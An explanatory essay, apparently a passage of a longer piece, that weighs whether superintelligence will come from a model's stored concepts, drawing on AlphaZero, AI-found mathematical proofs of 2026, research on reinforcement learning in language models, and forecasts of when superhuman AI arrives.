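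AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses both to search: it follows a promising line of moves, evaluates the position it reaches, and adds that evaluation to a running average for each move in the line. After repeating this hundreds of times, it plays the move it has explored most. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the move the search chose and the outcome of the game. The next search uses these better predictions, so the network and the search improve each other. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

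DeepMind measured how much search contributed in AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for Go. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The knowledge stored in the network was therefore enough for professional play, but the program needed search to go far beyond that level.

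### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned concepts, some of them new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its internal state that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept a direction as a concept only if it passed two tests. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn the concept from example positions and apply it to others. The concept also had to be easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, as a sign that people didn't already know it.

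Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

In 1973 psychologists estimated that a chess master recognises tens of thousands of patterns. A few more would barely change that total, so if the grandmasters learned something from them, it was because those few were useful. The study of the grandmasters also suggests that people can understand at least some of a superhuman player's concepts.

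A defender of the larger argument can reply that chess is a single domain, while superintelligence requires skill in nearly all of them. The history of AI supports this reply. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues) that agents trained from scratch became superhuman only at their own task. Later agents started from language models already trained on a huge range of text. A large store of concepts may therefore matter more for breadth than for superhuman skill in one field.

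### Patel's question about discoveries

Language models had broad knowledge for years without discovering much. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields had not made discoveries by connecting ideas across them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel answers that models now do this on a large scale in mathematics.

Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. The models of 2023 already stored far more facts than any mathematician knows, so a shortage of stored knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason they made no discoveries. Later models may also store more, but the largest known change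 was that developers trained them to reason at length and rewarded correct results.

### What the proofs of 2026 drew on

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four neighbours one unit away. With a spacing of 1/5 it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight diagonal neighbours. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids, which would mean that, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough.

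An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and mathematicians outside the company checked the proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that a November study in the journal PNAS found that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, could reproduce the result by itself in eight attempts, so the ability was not unique to the internal model.

The result on matrix multiplication depended more visibly on broad knowledge. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models first reduced the exponent to 9/4, using a theory developed by the mathematician Volker Strassen. Several human researchers then proved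 the same bound in their own ways. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps and the best possible method takes a billion.

The November proof connects two problems that seem unrelated. If a faster method existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist. Patel had asked about this kind of connection in 2023.

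OpenAI seems to have overlooked one of its model's results. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that the paper also showed that when logic circuits check a list, the number of steps must grow faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Outside researchers pointed out the result, and one of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may be more important than the result about matrices.

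The third result answers a question about linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. A smaller space within the whole is invariant if the operator sends every vector in it to a vector in the same space. For example, a rotation in three dimensions leaves its axis in place, so the axis is invariant. If the vectors use complex numbers and the whole space has a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant space other than zero and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether this also holds in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

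Anthropic's Claude solved the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces where the idea came from. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had published earlier that autumn for a weaker version. OpenAI's operator was made of blocks separated by projections that commute with the operator, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. But each such projection picks out an invariant subspace, which a counterexample to the full problem cannot have. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with tiny disturbances, and it had a proof by 14 November.

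Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing of the five-page paper. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the version for the proof checker Lean is 3,640 lines long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside rebuild that passed three proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces.

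Claude needed a good grasp of operator theory to use OpenAI's construction, but it learned the construction itself by reading, nine days before the proof. A count of the concepts in Claude's parameters would not include that construction.

Google's proof of Hadwiger's covering conjecture in three dimensions relied more on one new concept than on a large supply of existing ones. The conjecture says that eight smaller copies of any solid without dents or holes are enough to cover it. Equivalently, eight distant lamps are enough to light its whole surface. According to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026), AI solvers using Gemini 4 placed two lamps on opposite sides of the solid and named the thin band left dark the "shadow boundary", which was the new concept. They then divided the band into six pieces, each of which one lamp can light. Human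 experts simplified the proof somewhat, and it now takes about six pages of elementary geometry.

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge directed the work, and that Claude then made progress in areas where his expertise was limited. The work produced more than 250,000 pages of material, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, and the first Lean version of the proof had 17 million lines. Anthropic researchers and an AI agent later produced a version with about 76,000 lines.

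### Why a reliable checker matters so much

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If a checker can recognise correct proofs, the chance of finding one in 5,000 attempts is more than 99%. Without a checker, an answer picked at random from the 5,000 would be correct 0.1% of the time. The model and its concepts are the same in both cases. A checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

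Even the best models still need this filter. Maier notes that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version. Zenil told Nautilus that the systems behind recent proofs are no longer language models alone, because developers have connected them to formal logic tools. His description fits the Lean proofs better than the unit-distance result, which human mathematicians checked.

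Many fields have no automatic checker like Lean. According to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that progress in automatically checked fields does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. Researchers cannot test 5,000 candidate drugs on patients the way they can check 5,000 proofs. A model can still use its knowledge to choose better candidates, so a lack of quick checks would slow progress rather than stop it.

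Mathematics involves more than proofs. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of study. The shadow boundary is a new concept, but the solvers invented it to answer a question Hadwiger had asked in 1957. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds missing.

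Success in mathematics has also misled people about general ability before. In the June 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the Olympiad could do anything a human can. Sanderson had expected the gold medal to be just another benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

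The reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length may only draw out what they stored during pretraining. If so, they must have already stored everything needed for superhuman mathematics, which would be the strongest support for the argument that superintelligence will emerge from stored concepts.

Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. Each model got k attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models solved more when k was large.

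For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. It solves about 2% of the problems with one attempt at each, but more than 99% with 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might produce a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. That model is much more useful, but it scores 70% no matter how many attempts it gets, so the range of problems it can solve has narrowed.

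Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Random guessing is much less likely to produce a long proof or a working program.

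Other researchers disagree that the base model sets the limit. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve problems their base models never solved in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a planned order, called a curriculum, can also take a model beyond what its base model can solve. One reason this could work is that easier problems can raise a model's skill until it sometimes solves a hard one. Before then, it learns nothing from the hard problem, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Once some attempts succeed, the reward can guide its learning.

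Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested a claim close to Premise 4. They first taught a model invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model became better at pairs it had not practised and at longer chains. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. In this experiment, the base model already had the separate operations, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them.

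AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can in principle create ability from nothing, because its network started with random parameters and no knowledge of chess. The dispute is about how far reinforcement learning, in the amounts and with the methods used on language models, takes those models beyond what they learned from text.

The answer also depends on what it means for a model to contain a solution. A base model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, including proofs that nobody has written yet. Suppose a proof takes 50 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would find the proof about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. If training raises the chance per decision to 95%, the model finds it about once in 13. Without the training, nobody would ever have seen the proof, though one can say that the base model already contained it and training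 only drew it out. Even on this view, the base model contains a very large number of possible lines of reasoning, and having more concepts does not by itself make the right one more likely.

### What forecasters count

Forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate from measured trends or from models of how AI research speeds itself up. Some use benchmark indices such as Epoch's. Zenil objects that developers optimise their models for tests based on human abilities. On his team's test of abstraction and prediction, some newer models did worse than older ones.

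Many forecasts also rely on growth in computing power. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of computing power for AI has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Other forecasts use the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* extrapolated a doubling of this length every seven months and expected models to complete a full day's work, with a 50% success rate, in early 2027. Models reached that length sooner on many software tasks.

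In late 2026 the speed of AI research became the most influential input to forecasts of superintelligence. According to Patel, the evaluation group METR concluded in November that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Several forecasters then moved their dates earlier, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

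The resulting forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
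| Panel of experts | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same event | median of 2047, if it happens this century |

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then to make years of progress in a single year. Patel reasons that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models do well, because many of its results can be checked automatically. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists possible measures, such as loss on unseen text, how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor.

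Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with roughly fixed amounts of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this feedback loop would continue for long, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not, and expects that weaknesses such as the need for so much data will disappear as research accelerates.

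The speed of such a loop also depends on how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress cannot become infinitely fast within a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). But if training a new model makes every round last at least three months, at most eight rounds fit into that time.

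The panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predictions. The panel's dates are 17 to 20 years later than Patel's, even though the panel was forecasting when AI will outdo 90% of professionals, which is an easier goal than matching the best experts in every field. The panel answered in April and May, so it could not consider METR's report or the mathematical results of the following months.

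None of these forecasts is based on the number of concepts a model holds. Amodei doesn't mention it either when explaining what drives progress, though he had suggested that larger networks learn rarer patterns. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the seven factors Amodei considers important: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and variety, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep training stable.

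Stored concepts matter to these forecasts only indirectly, because they may affect a model's loss. Patel comes closest to arguing from stored concepts, crediting models with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which requires knowing those fields. But Patel pairs this ability with persistence, and the forecast depends on how quickly AI systems can test the connections they find.
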